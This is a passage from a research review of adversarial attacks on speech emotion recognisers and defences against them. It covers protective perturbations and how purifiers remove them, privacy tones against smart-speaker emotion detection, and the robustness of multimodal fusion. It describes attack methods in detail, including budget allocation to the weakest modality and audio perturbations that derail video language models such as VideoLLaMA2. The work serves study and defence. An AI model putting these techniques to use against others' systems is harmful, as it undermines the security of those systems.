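Speech research uses similar terms for other things. In *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, "proactive defence" means hardening the model in advance, for example through adversarial training. In voice-cloning research, a protective perturbation is meant to make software fail when it tries to imitate a speaker. Pal, Juvela and colleagues list ten such methods in *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech*. One of these, *SafeSpeech* (2025), reports that its protection withstands noise removal and training methods meant to overcome it. Pal and colleagues nevertheless consider two problems open for the field. Modern purifiers can remove the protection, and it transfers poorly between cloning systems that are built differently.

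Research on voice anonymisation has tested this kind of protection in more detail. An anonymiser changes a speaker's voice but keeps the words. To identify the speaker, an attacker can collect ordinary recordings of likely speakers, perhaps from social media, run them through the same anonymiser and compare the results with the anonymised recording.

Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, protect those ordinary recordings before the speaker posts them. They add noise that makes the anonymiser produce garbled speech, which leaves the attacker with nothing useful to compare. Like a neural codec, the anonymiser turns each short slice of speech into a list of numbers hₜ and replaces it with a codebook entry. To get a useful gradient, the defence maximises the average distance between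 the lists before and after adding the noise:

(1/T) · Σₜ |hₜ − hₜ′|₁

If the distance is large enough, the anonymiser selects a different entry. The search stops when 95% of the entries have changed or after 700 steps, whichever comes first.

The table shows equal error rates for the stronger of two attackers against two anonymisers, B4 and B5. An equal error rate of 50% would mean the attacker was guessing. The last column gives a transcriber's word error rate on the protected recordings, with B4 before the slash and B5 after it.

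| Noise limit | SNR | Attacker's error, B4 | Attacker's error, B5 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 14.3% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 50 dB | 20.0% | 26.3% | 2.1% / 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 44 dB | 30.6% | 37.3% | 2.4% / 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 34 dB | 44.5% | 47.4% | 7.0% / 2.2% |
| No limit | 27 dB | 45.1% | 46.6% | 29.6% / 2.6% |

With a noise limit of 0.3, the attacker does little better than guessing, and the SNR is 4 dB higher than Mousavi and colleagues allowed their attacker. The protection doesn't depend on which speaker recogniser the attacker uses, because the noise targets the anonymiser. The defender knows which anonymiser to target, but a speaker who posts a recording rarely knows which emotion recogniser will later process it.

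Panariello and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to clean the protected recordings for B4. Adding faint random noise or using the AudioPure purifier reduced the attacker's error to 20–22%. A diffusion model trained on speech with adversarial perturbations almost completely undid the protection at every noise limit up to 0.3. The paper's introduction says the privacy gains persist against attackers who try purification, but this result contradicts that for the quieter forms of protection. Panariello and colleagues argue that the defence still makes more work for the attacker, but an attacker can reuse a trained purifier, so the extra work per recording may be modest.

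### How much does the remover need to know?

*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares removers with different amounts of knowledge. An ignorant remover uses standard clean-up methods. A semi-informed remover can generate examples and train on pairs of original and perturbed speech. A well-informed remover trains together with the network that produces the perturbations.

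The perturbations disguise the speaker's identity. MI-FGSM takes many gradient steps on each recording, while SSED uses a trained network to produce a perturbation in one pass. The table gives a speaker recogniser's error rates on male voices, using the best remover of each kind. The error rate on the original recordings was 1.2%.

| Perturbation | Left in place | Ignorant | Semi-informed | Well-informed |
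|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 56.7% | 13.0% | 30.7% | – |
| SSED | 18.6% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

For MI-FGSM, the ignorant remover that added random noise restored recognition better than the semi-informed one. However, the noise lowered the SNR relative to the original recording from 31 to 24 dB, while the semi-informed remover raised it to 35 dB. An attacker who only wants recognition to work again can therefore succeed without restoring the original recording.

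The SSED results may overstate how easily such perturbations can be removed, because Chen and colleagues trained that generator together with a remover. When they trained a generator and a remover separately, the remover raised the SNR only from 33 to 36 dB, but it still lowered the speaker recogniser's error rate from 24.0% to 1.5%, making the disguise almost useless.

The well-informed remover is a poor model of an attacker, since a defender is unlikely to train the protection with an attacker's help. In an earlier conference paper on the same method, *On the Generation and Removal of Speaker Adversarial Perturbation for Voice-Privacy Protection* (2024), the remover is meant for an authorised person, such as the speaker, who wants the original sound back.

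The semi-informed remover is a more realistic threat to preemptive defences. Anyone who can run the protection software on their own recordings can collect pairs of original and protected speech to train a remover, without knowing the software's parameters. Wang and colleagues did not include a remover trained this way in their reversal tests on images. An emotion version of the defence would need to be tested against one.

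### Hiding emotion from an unwanted recogniser

Gao and colleagues note that speakers may not want anyone to analyse their emotions. A speaker can then add an adversarial perturbation to their speech for privacy, which makes the company that runs the recogniser the attacker trying to get around it.

*Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection via Acoustic Adversarial Evasion* (Testa, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) presents such a system for smart speaker users. The device, DARE-GP, plays three quiet tones when it detects the wake word. It uses the same tones for every command, so it doesn't need to predict what the user will say.

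A search called genetic programming chooses the tones in advance. Like PixelAttack, it repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates. Each candidate's score is

deception × transcription

The deception part rises when the tones make a surrogate emotion recogniser less confident in the correct label, with a bonus for each wrong answer. The transcription part falls to zero if the tones change any transcript in the test batch, which prevents the search from succeeding by drowning out the speech.

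Testa and colleagues developed the tones on RAVDESS, adjusted them using a tenth of TESS and tested them on other phrases from TESS. They counted a success only if the emotion label was wrong and the transcript was right. The tones succeeded on 67% to 85% of the recordings with six unseen recognisers, but on only 30% with a recogniser built on wav2vec. TESS contains only two voices, and the researchers had tuned the tones to both, so a household with more varied voices could get different results.

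For comparison, FGSM and PGD fooled the surrogate on more than 90% of recordings when they changed its input features directly. When Testa and colleagues turned the altered features back into sound, neither attack succeeded against the other recognisers because the speech was too garbled to transcribe. This supports the concern that attacks on features may not produce usable recordings.

DARE-GP was also tested in a room, with a small loudspeaker playing its tones while touching an Amazon Echo or Echo Dot. The success rate was about 81% when the speech came from one foot away and 71% at nine feet, a distance tested only with the Echo Dot. Amazon's transcripts had word error rates of only 1% to 2%. The loudest tones measured 50 decibels, and the background noise was 46 decibels. So a perturbation played aloud can mislead emotion recognition, at least when the loudspeaker touches the microphone's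 housing.

#### What if the company retrains?

Testa and colleagues tried several countermeasures that a company might use, including resampling the audio and filtering out narrow bands around the tones. None lowered the tones' success rate by more than about nine percentage points. The researchers suggest that the filter also removes parts of the voice that the recogniser needs. But a company could train its recogniser on speech filtered in the same way, so that it works without those parts.

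They did not test retraining, which they assume is impossible because the company has neither the user's undisturbed speech nor the true emotions. This assumption seems too strong, since a company could mix the tones into a public corpus with known labels and train on the result. The device plays the same tones with every command, so stored recordings would help the company find them. Latif, Rana and Qadir had success training on the attacker's background noise, which suggests that retraining could work at least partly.

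The user can respond in turn. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021) aims to stop software from transcribing speech, using a network that predicts a suitable perturbation from what the speaker said a moment earlier. The researchers fine-tuned the transcriber on perturbed speech, then retrained the camouflage against it. They did the same with a denoiser placed in front of the transcriber. But a new camouflage can protect only future speech. A company that has stored last year's recordings can analyse them again with each new recogniser, and the speaker can no longer change them.

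Replacing emotional cues might protect speech for longer than covering them with noise. *Emotionless* (2019) converts emotional speech into neutral-sounding speech before it reaches a voice assistant. It reports a 96% drop in emotion recognition accuracy, but the average word error rate was 35%, which would make an assistant frustrating to use. *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* (2025) considers the simpler option of letting people disguise their emotions with ordinary audio-editing tools. Both approaches change how the voice sounds, so they wouldn't suit someone who wants human listeners to hear the emotion.

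### Where a preemptive defence could be used

A preemptive defence needs a trusted step between the speaker and the attacker. At the outsourced call centre from earlier, the phone system could protect each call before the staff receive the file. But it could also attach a digital signature, which would let the client's software reject any altered file. Signing wouldn't require guessing the caller's emotion. Preemptive protection makes more sense when the file has to go through legitimate changes, such as compression, that would break a signature.

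Live speech is hard both to protect and to attack because nobody has the whole utterance in advance. The defence also covers only recordings that someone has processed, so the recogniser remains just as vulnerable to attacks on any other speech.

Protecting speech in advance doesn't help when the speaker is the attacker. A job applicant who wants to seem calm can alter the recording before uploading it, and any protection the company adds afterwards may strengthen the attack. In the toy example, the applicant's attack lowers the score to −0.18. If the company's software then guesses "calm" and protects that label, the score falls further, to −0.66.

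## Do words or a face make the recogniser harder to fool?

Many emotion recognisers use a transcript of the words, a video of the speaker's face, or both, as well as the voice. Researchers call each kind of input a modality, and combining them fusion. If an attacker changes only the sound, the words and the face still provide unaltered evidence, so a fused recogniser should resist attacks that fool a voice-only one.

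Recognisers that combine speech with words or a face are more robust to mild damage. But an ordinary fused model can do worse under gradient-based attacks than a model that never received the attacked modality.

### Where the modalities meet

Early fusion joins the features of all the modalities into one list, which a single network classifies. Middle fusion gives each modality its own network and uses a further network to combine what those networks compute. Late fusion gives each modality a complete recogniser and combines their answers with a simple rule, such as an average. Researchers draw these boundaries differently. For example, *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Transcripts* (Li, Bell and Lai, 2024) uses "early fusion" for joining the outputs of two large pre-trained networks, which others would call middle fusion.

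Suppose a late-fusion system chooses between "angry" and "calm" by averaging the probabilities it gets from the words and the voice. For one angry caller, the probability of anger is 0.6 from the words and 0.8 from the voice. The average is 0.7, so the label is "angry". An attack that lowers the voice probability to 0.1 reduces the average to 0.35 and changes the label to "calm", although the words alone would still produce "angry".

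Adding a face that gives anger 0.7 still leaves the average too low to keep the anger label, at (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.47. Taking the median instead keeps the label, because the attack lowers the median only from 0.7 to 0.6 and cannot push it any lower through the voice alone. But this works only if the words and the face both point to the right emotion. If the caller's words were bland and gave anger 0.4, the same attack would lower the median from 0.7 to 0.4.

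Averaging probabilities at least limits how far one modality can pull down the result, because no probability falls below zero. Many networks instead average the raw scores from which they compute the probabilities, and raw scores have no lower limit. Suppose nine unattacked modalities each gave anger a probability of 0.7. Even if the attack drove the voice's probability to zero, the average would be 0.63. The corresponding nine raw scores add up to about 7.6, so a voice score of −8 would make the total negative.

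In early and middle fusion, the network learns how to combine the modalities, and nothing in ordinary training limits the influence of any one of them. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute gradients through the whole system and change only the sound:

max over δ in Δ of J(x_voice + δ, x_words, x_face, y)

This is a single-source attack, which changes one modality and leaves the others as they were.

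### Hidden words and shifted pitch

Cohen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Masking important information to assess the robustness of a multimodal classifier*, built a middle-fusion recogniser for IEMOCAP. It joins 256 numbers from a network based on wav2vec 2.0 to 256 numbers from one based on BERT, a language model, and uses them to classify the emotion as frustrated, angry, sad or happy. They damaged the test recordings in several ways and compared the fused recogniser with versions that used only words or only voice.

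| Damage | Words only | Voice only | Words and voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 58.4% | 75.8% |
| Adjectives hidden | 62.0% | – | 71.8% |
| Nouns hidden | 58.2% | – | 69.4% |
| Pitch shifted | – | 52.3% | 73.8% |
| Nouns hidden and pitch shifted | – | – | 67.3% |
| White noise added to the voice | – | – | 57.5% |
| Silence in place of the voice | – | – | 63.0% |
| No words | – | – | 45.1% |

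With the pitch shifted, the voice-only recogniser lost 6.1 points and the fused recogniser, which uses both voice and words, lost only 2.0. With the nouns hidden, the words-only recogniser lost 9.3 points and the fused one lost 6.4. With both changes at once, the fused recogniser lost 8.5 points, about the sum of its separate losses.

The software shifted each recording's pitch up or down by one semitone at random, without using the recogniser. Hiding the adjectives lowered the words-only recogniser's score by just 0.8 points more than hiding the same number of random words. None of this damage was an optimised attack, so the experiment supports fusion as protection against ordinary faults. That protection is useful but much easier to achieve than protection against an adversary.

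The white-noise result suggests the opposite. With an intact transcript and a noisy voice, the fused recogniser scored ten points lower than the recogniser that used only the transcript. The noise was loud, about equal to speech with an average amplitude of 0.1, but the fused recogniser also scored below the transcript-only one when the voice was silent. It had been trained only on clean pairs, so nothing in its training pushed it to learn when to ignore the voice.

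Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Emotion Recognition With Spiking Transformers*, used gradient attacks to test a recogniser that combines face, voice and text in a spiking neural network, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous values. They report gains of 3.60–4.01% and 7.03–13.73% over baseline models under FGSM, BIM and PGD. The comparison is between different designs, so it does not show how much adding words or a face helps.

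The pulses also make the gains hard to interpret. A unit either fires or doesn't, so both training and attacks need a smooth substitute for the gradient, as with rounding. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacks using the same substitute as training may be ineffective and give "a false sense of security". That paper tries several substitutes on each input until one works. The emotion study's abstract does not state whether its attacks did something similar, so some of the gain could come from attacks that failed because their substitute was poor.

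### One modality against the rest

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, tested audio-visual fusion against standard gradient attacks, but for recognising events rather than emotions. They used two datasets, one of solo performances on 11 instruments and one of 27 kinds of activity, such as chopping wood and tap dancing. The network receives a waveform and one video frame, computes a list of features from each, joins the lists and classifies the result.

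| Input | Instruments, FGSM | Instruments, PGD | Activities, FGSM | Activities, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, sound attacked | 50.0% | 13.5% | 33.4% | 6.2% |
| Both, video attacked | 25.0% | 1.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% |
| Both, both attacked | 15.4% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.8% |

Without an attack, the fused network scored 88.5% on instruments and 72.4% on activities, while a network using only video scored 81.7% and 66.1%. Adding sound raised accuracy on instruments by about 7 points, but an attacker could then cut accuracy to 13.5% by changing only the sound. The video-only network would be far more accurate under such attacks because it doesn't use sound.

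Tian and Xu also compared five ways of combining the two lists of features. Joining them end to end and adding them worked equally well on clean instrument videos, but when FGSM changed both inputs, accuracy was 15.4% with joining and 3.9% with adding. They suggest that more mixing inside the fusion step weakens the network. The test set has only 104 videos, so these accuracies represent 16 and 4 correct answers, and FGSM is a one-step attack.

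The closest evidence on emotion is in *USURP* by Low, Phan and colleagues (2023), who attacked multimodal emotion recognisers with universal perturbations, each prepared in advance to work on many inputs. A perturbation on any single modality easily fooled standard models, and their method had high success rates and transferred better between models. Such perturbations would suit an attack on a live call. The abstract gives no success rates or perturbation sizes, so it establishes the weakness but doesn't show how quiet the attack can be.

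Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, attacked much larger models that answer questions about a video using its picture and sound. They too prepared one perturbation for many clips and changed only the sound. Their strongest attack combined several aims, including moving the output of the model's audio network away from its usual value and drawing the model's attention towards the sound. On one set of questions, it changed 96% of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers, reducing its accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%.

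That perturbation had about four times as much energy as the original sound, so anyone listening would have noticed it. But loudness alone doesn't explain the result, because another of their attacks, which directly lowered the probability of the right answer, had about 14 times the sound's energy and changed only 10% of the answers. An attack on the audio network alone changed 89% with about 1.5 times the sound's energy.

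The 96% also depends on the questions, since the same perturbation changed 14% of the correct answers on a set about musical performances. Transfer between models was weak, but Hussain and colleagues tested it with an attack that changed only 10% of answers on the model it was made for, so a stronger attack might transfer better. In the published version of the study, they add simulated room echoes and report that the attacks still work. The study shows what an attack on sound can do to a fused model, but it gives no rate for SER because none of the tasks was emotion recognition.

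### Training a model to find the odd one out

A fused model would be safer if it could tell which modality to ignore. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, trained one to do this. Each of k modalities has a fixed network that turns it into features zᵢ. A small extra network, o, compares all the features and gives k + 1 probabilities, one for an attack on each modality and one for no attack. The model also has k + 1 fusion networks. Each of the first k leaves out a different modality, and the last uses everything. The output is

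Σᵢ oᵢ(z) · eᵢ(z)

where eᵢ is the fusion network that leaves out modality i. If o is confident that someone has changed the voice, nearly all the weight goes to the network that uses only the words and the face.

The training procedure attacks each modality in turn, using gradients computed through the complete model. It trains o to identify which modality was attacked and the fusion networks to give the right answer despite the attack. Only the parts that combine the modalities receive this adversarial training.

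One of the tests used CMU-MOSI, a collection of 93 film-review videos. The task was to classify the speaker's sentiment as positive or negative, which is narrower than recognising emotion because an angry review and a sad one are both negative. The attacker knew the whole defence and either used ten steps of PGD on the voice features or the video, or replaced one word per sentence.

| Model | No attack | Voice attacked | Video attacked | Text attacked |
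|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features, ordinary training | 79.8% | 56.9% | 51.2% | 39.5% |
| Averaged scores, ordinary training | 78.1% | 52.6% | 49.4% | 35.5% |
| Earlier gated fusion, trained on attacks | 78.8% | 69.3% | 64.2% | 59.4% |
| Odd-one-out defence | 82.0% | 73.2% | 69.9% | 66.1% |
| Model trained without the attacked modality | – | 78.6% | 73.4% | 69.8% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Under attack, the odd-one-out defence beat the ordinary models by 16 to 31 points, and it lost no accuracy on clean clips. The paper's abstract reports gains of 1.6 to 6.7 points on sentiment over the best earlier defences, but the smallest gain under attack in its main results is 2.6 points. Those results also cover a seven-level version of the task. The extra network correctly identified which modality was attacked, or that none was, 86% to 95% of the time.

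The voice adds little to accuracy here, since a model without it scores 78.6%, only 1.2 points below the ordinary model that uses every modality. Yet an attack on the voice lowers the ordinary model's score by 23 points. How much a modality adds to accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an attack on it can do.

Leaving out the voice is a serious alternative to the defence. Accuracy would be 78.6% whether or not anyone attacked the voice, whereas the odd-one-out model scores 82.0% without an attack and 73.2% under one. By these figures, the odd-one-out model gives more correct answers overall unless attackers alter more than about 38% of the recordings. Emotion recognition would lose more by dropping the voice, which added 8 points to the result from words alone in Cohen and colleagues' IEMOCAP experiment.

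This is a better test than most SER defences have had, because the attacker computed gradients through the defence. But the attack ran for only ten steps, and a longer search might find more failures. The voice attack changed acoustic features, which an attacker would still have to turn into sound. Yang and colleagues also found that attacks computed on a single-modality network could fool the ordinary fused models, even when the attacker knew nothing about the other inputs or how the model combined them.

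### Is a transcript a second opinion?

The median and odd-one-out defences both rely on an attack on the voice leaving the words unchanged. That holds if a person typed the transcript, but in a working product the words usually come from transcription software that processes the altered recording.

In the earlier example, the median score for anger stayed at 0.6 because the score from the words stayed at 0.6. If the attack also garbles the transcript and lowers that score to 0.45, the three scores become 0.45, 0.1 and 0.7. The median is then 0.45, and the label changes to "calm".

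Li and colleagues measured how ordinary transcription errors affect emotion recognition on IEMOCAP, using eleven transcription models. A text-only recogniser scored 63.2% with perfect transcripts. Its score barely fell at a word error rate of 12%, but dropped to 52.8% at 40%. When they added the voice, the largest loss was only 3.5 to 4.4 points, depending on the fusion method. The voice made up for most of the transcription errors, but the audio was undamaged, and an attacker who disturbs both the words and the voice would remove that help.

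The 10-point loss from text alone gives a rough idea of what an untargeted attack on the transcript could do, because the 38% word error rate that Prescott and colleagues caused in Whisper is close to the worst case that Li and colleagues tested. But an attacker can also choose the errors. On CMU-MOSI, replacing one word per sentence lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 79.8% to 39.5%, and Qin and colleagues made a transcription system return an entire sentence of their choice. An attacker might combine the two by altering the sound so that the software mistranscribes one important word, though none of these studies tested that on emotion recognition.

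A single perturbation could plausibly mislead both the transcriber and the network that judges the voice. *DUAP* (2026) used one universal perturbation against both transcription and speaker recognition, with high success rates across five transcription and six speaker models. Its gradient analysis found no inherent conflict between the two aims. Speaker recognition is a relevant comparison because, like emotion recognition, it depends on how a voice sounds. In *SOUNDBREAK*, two of the perturbations computed on the video model also caused Whisper to fail on over 97% of recordings, though only with severe distortion.

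An attack can change the predicted emotion while leaving the transcript correct, as the tones of Testa and colleagues did. The transcript would remain useful evidence against that kind of attack. An attacker who garbles the words also risks exposure, since an employee can notice a nonsensical transcript more easily than a wrong emotion label. A face is more independent evidence than a transcript because the software doesn't derive it from the sound, but a call centre can't see the caller's face during a phone call.

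### Irony looks like an attack

If a caller says "great, another hour on hold" in a furious voice, the cheerful words don't match the voice. A system that uses only words and voice can detect the mismatch, but it has no third modality to help it decide whether someone altered the sound or the caller is being ironic. Yang and colleagues designed their defence for three or more modalities.

*Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) measures how often words and voice naturally disagree. It places both on the same three scales, for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems), and turns the distance between the two into a score from 0 to 1. The score agreed fairly well with human judgment (rank correlation 0.65).

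They then tested language models that accept audio on corpora of acted, conversational and spontaneous speech. When these models had the audio, a higher disagreement score raised the odds of an error in all three. On the acted corpus, however, disagreement seemed if anything to help ordinary classifiers trained on the valence, arousal and dominance values. Perhaps the classifiers learned that certain combinations of words and voice point to a particular emotion. If so, a defence that discards whichever modality disagrees would lose useful evidence. Jing and Laban caution that the two kinds of system differ in other ways, since they trained the classifiers for the task and only prompted the language models.

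In the conversational corpus, which comes from the television series *Friends*, about a fifth of the test utterances, such as "Okay.", contained no word from the researchers' list of words with emotional ratings. For these utterances, a text recogniser has little evidence with which to correct errors caused by an attack on the audio.

Adding a transcript can mislead the system even when nobody has tampered with it. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on neutrally worded sentences spoken with different emotions. One model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, named the right emotion 34.0% of the time from the audio alone, but only 19.8% of the time when it also had the transcript. On sarcastic speech, five models given both inputs scored between 36% and 43%, while always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 39%. These models date from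 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the voice. A model that relies mostly on words may be hard to fool through the voice, but relying on words also removes much of the reason for using the voice.

Natural disagreement would also cause many false alarms. Suppose a detector performs about as well as the sentiment detector of Yang and colleagues, flagging 95% of attacked recordings and 5% of unaltered ones. If attackers alter 10 recordings in every 1,000, the detector flags about 10 attacked recordings and 50 unaltered ones. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only makes the model give one modality less weight, but not if the company rejects the call or accuses the speaker.

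### When the attacker controls everything

Tian and Xu's ordinary fused network got every instrument wrong when PGD was applied to both sound and video. Their defence against attacks on both inputs trains the network to keep its sound and video features dissimilar, and rebuilds attacked features from stored features of clean clips. It raised accuracy on instruments from 15.4% to 42.3% when both inputs were attacked with FGSM, a one-step attack and the only one for which they report the defence's results.

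They also warn that apparent robustness to attacks on sound can be misleading. One earlier defence kept 81.7% accuracy when they attacked the sound, exactly what the video-only network scored, so it seems to have mostly ignored sound. Its accuracy fell to 37.5% when they attacked the video.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, start from the fact that some modalities are easier to attack than others. If an attacker divides a budget λ among the modalities in shares wₘ, a single small step raises the loss by approximately

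λ · Σₘ wₘ · ‖xₘ‖ · ‖∇ₘJ‖

Here, xₘ is the list of features for modality m, and ∇ₘJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to those features. Suppose the length of xₘ times the length of ∇ₘJ is 3 for the video and 1 each for the voice and the words. Splitting the budget equally raises the loss by about 1.7λ, while putting it all into the video raises the loss by 3λ. An attacker should therefore concentrate on the weakest modality, and the researchers built an attack that shifts the budget toward it.

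Their defence, VARMAT, adds a penalty to adversarial training:

β · Σₘ ‖∇ₘJ‖

The modality with the largest gradient contributes most to the penalty, so training reduces the model's sensitivity to that modality the most. The test used CMU-MOSEI, a larger collection of opinion videos labelled for both sentiment and emotion. The task appears to have been two-way sentiment classification. The attacks changed the video, voice and text features together, with λ = 0.5.

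| Model | No attack | PGD, equal shares | PGD, more on the weakest modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 55.8% | 55.1% |
| Adversarial training with VARMAT | 79.2% | 68.5% | 64.9% |

The gain of 12.7 points under ordinary PGD is the largest reported on this corpus. With three other kinds of adversarial training, the best gains were 4.5 to 6.1 points. The 55.8% from adversarial training alone is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the more common of two labels would score at least 50%.

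VARMAT's gains on other tasks vary. On a humour-detection dataset, it raised accuracy under attack by up to 22 points, from 36% to 58%. On spoken and written digits, the largest gain was 11 points, which brought accuracy under attack to only 13%.

A further experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues attacked the inputs instead of the features with λ = 0.1, weakens the main result. The model that had kept 68.5% in the feature test kept only 9.6%, while VARMAT with the other three kinds of training kept between 39% and 54%. The test was harsh because the input attack could produce values outside the natural range of a modality. But a real attacker can change only the inputs, so good results on features do not establish that the defence would work in practice.

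How much fusion helps therefore depends partly on which inputs the attacker can alter. The outsourced call-centre employee can alter only the sound directly, although doing so may also change the transcript. A job applicant who uploads a video interview chooses the words and can edit both the sound and the picture before submitting it, so a recogniser that also analyses the face gives the applicant one more input to alter.
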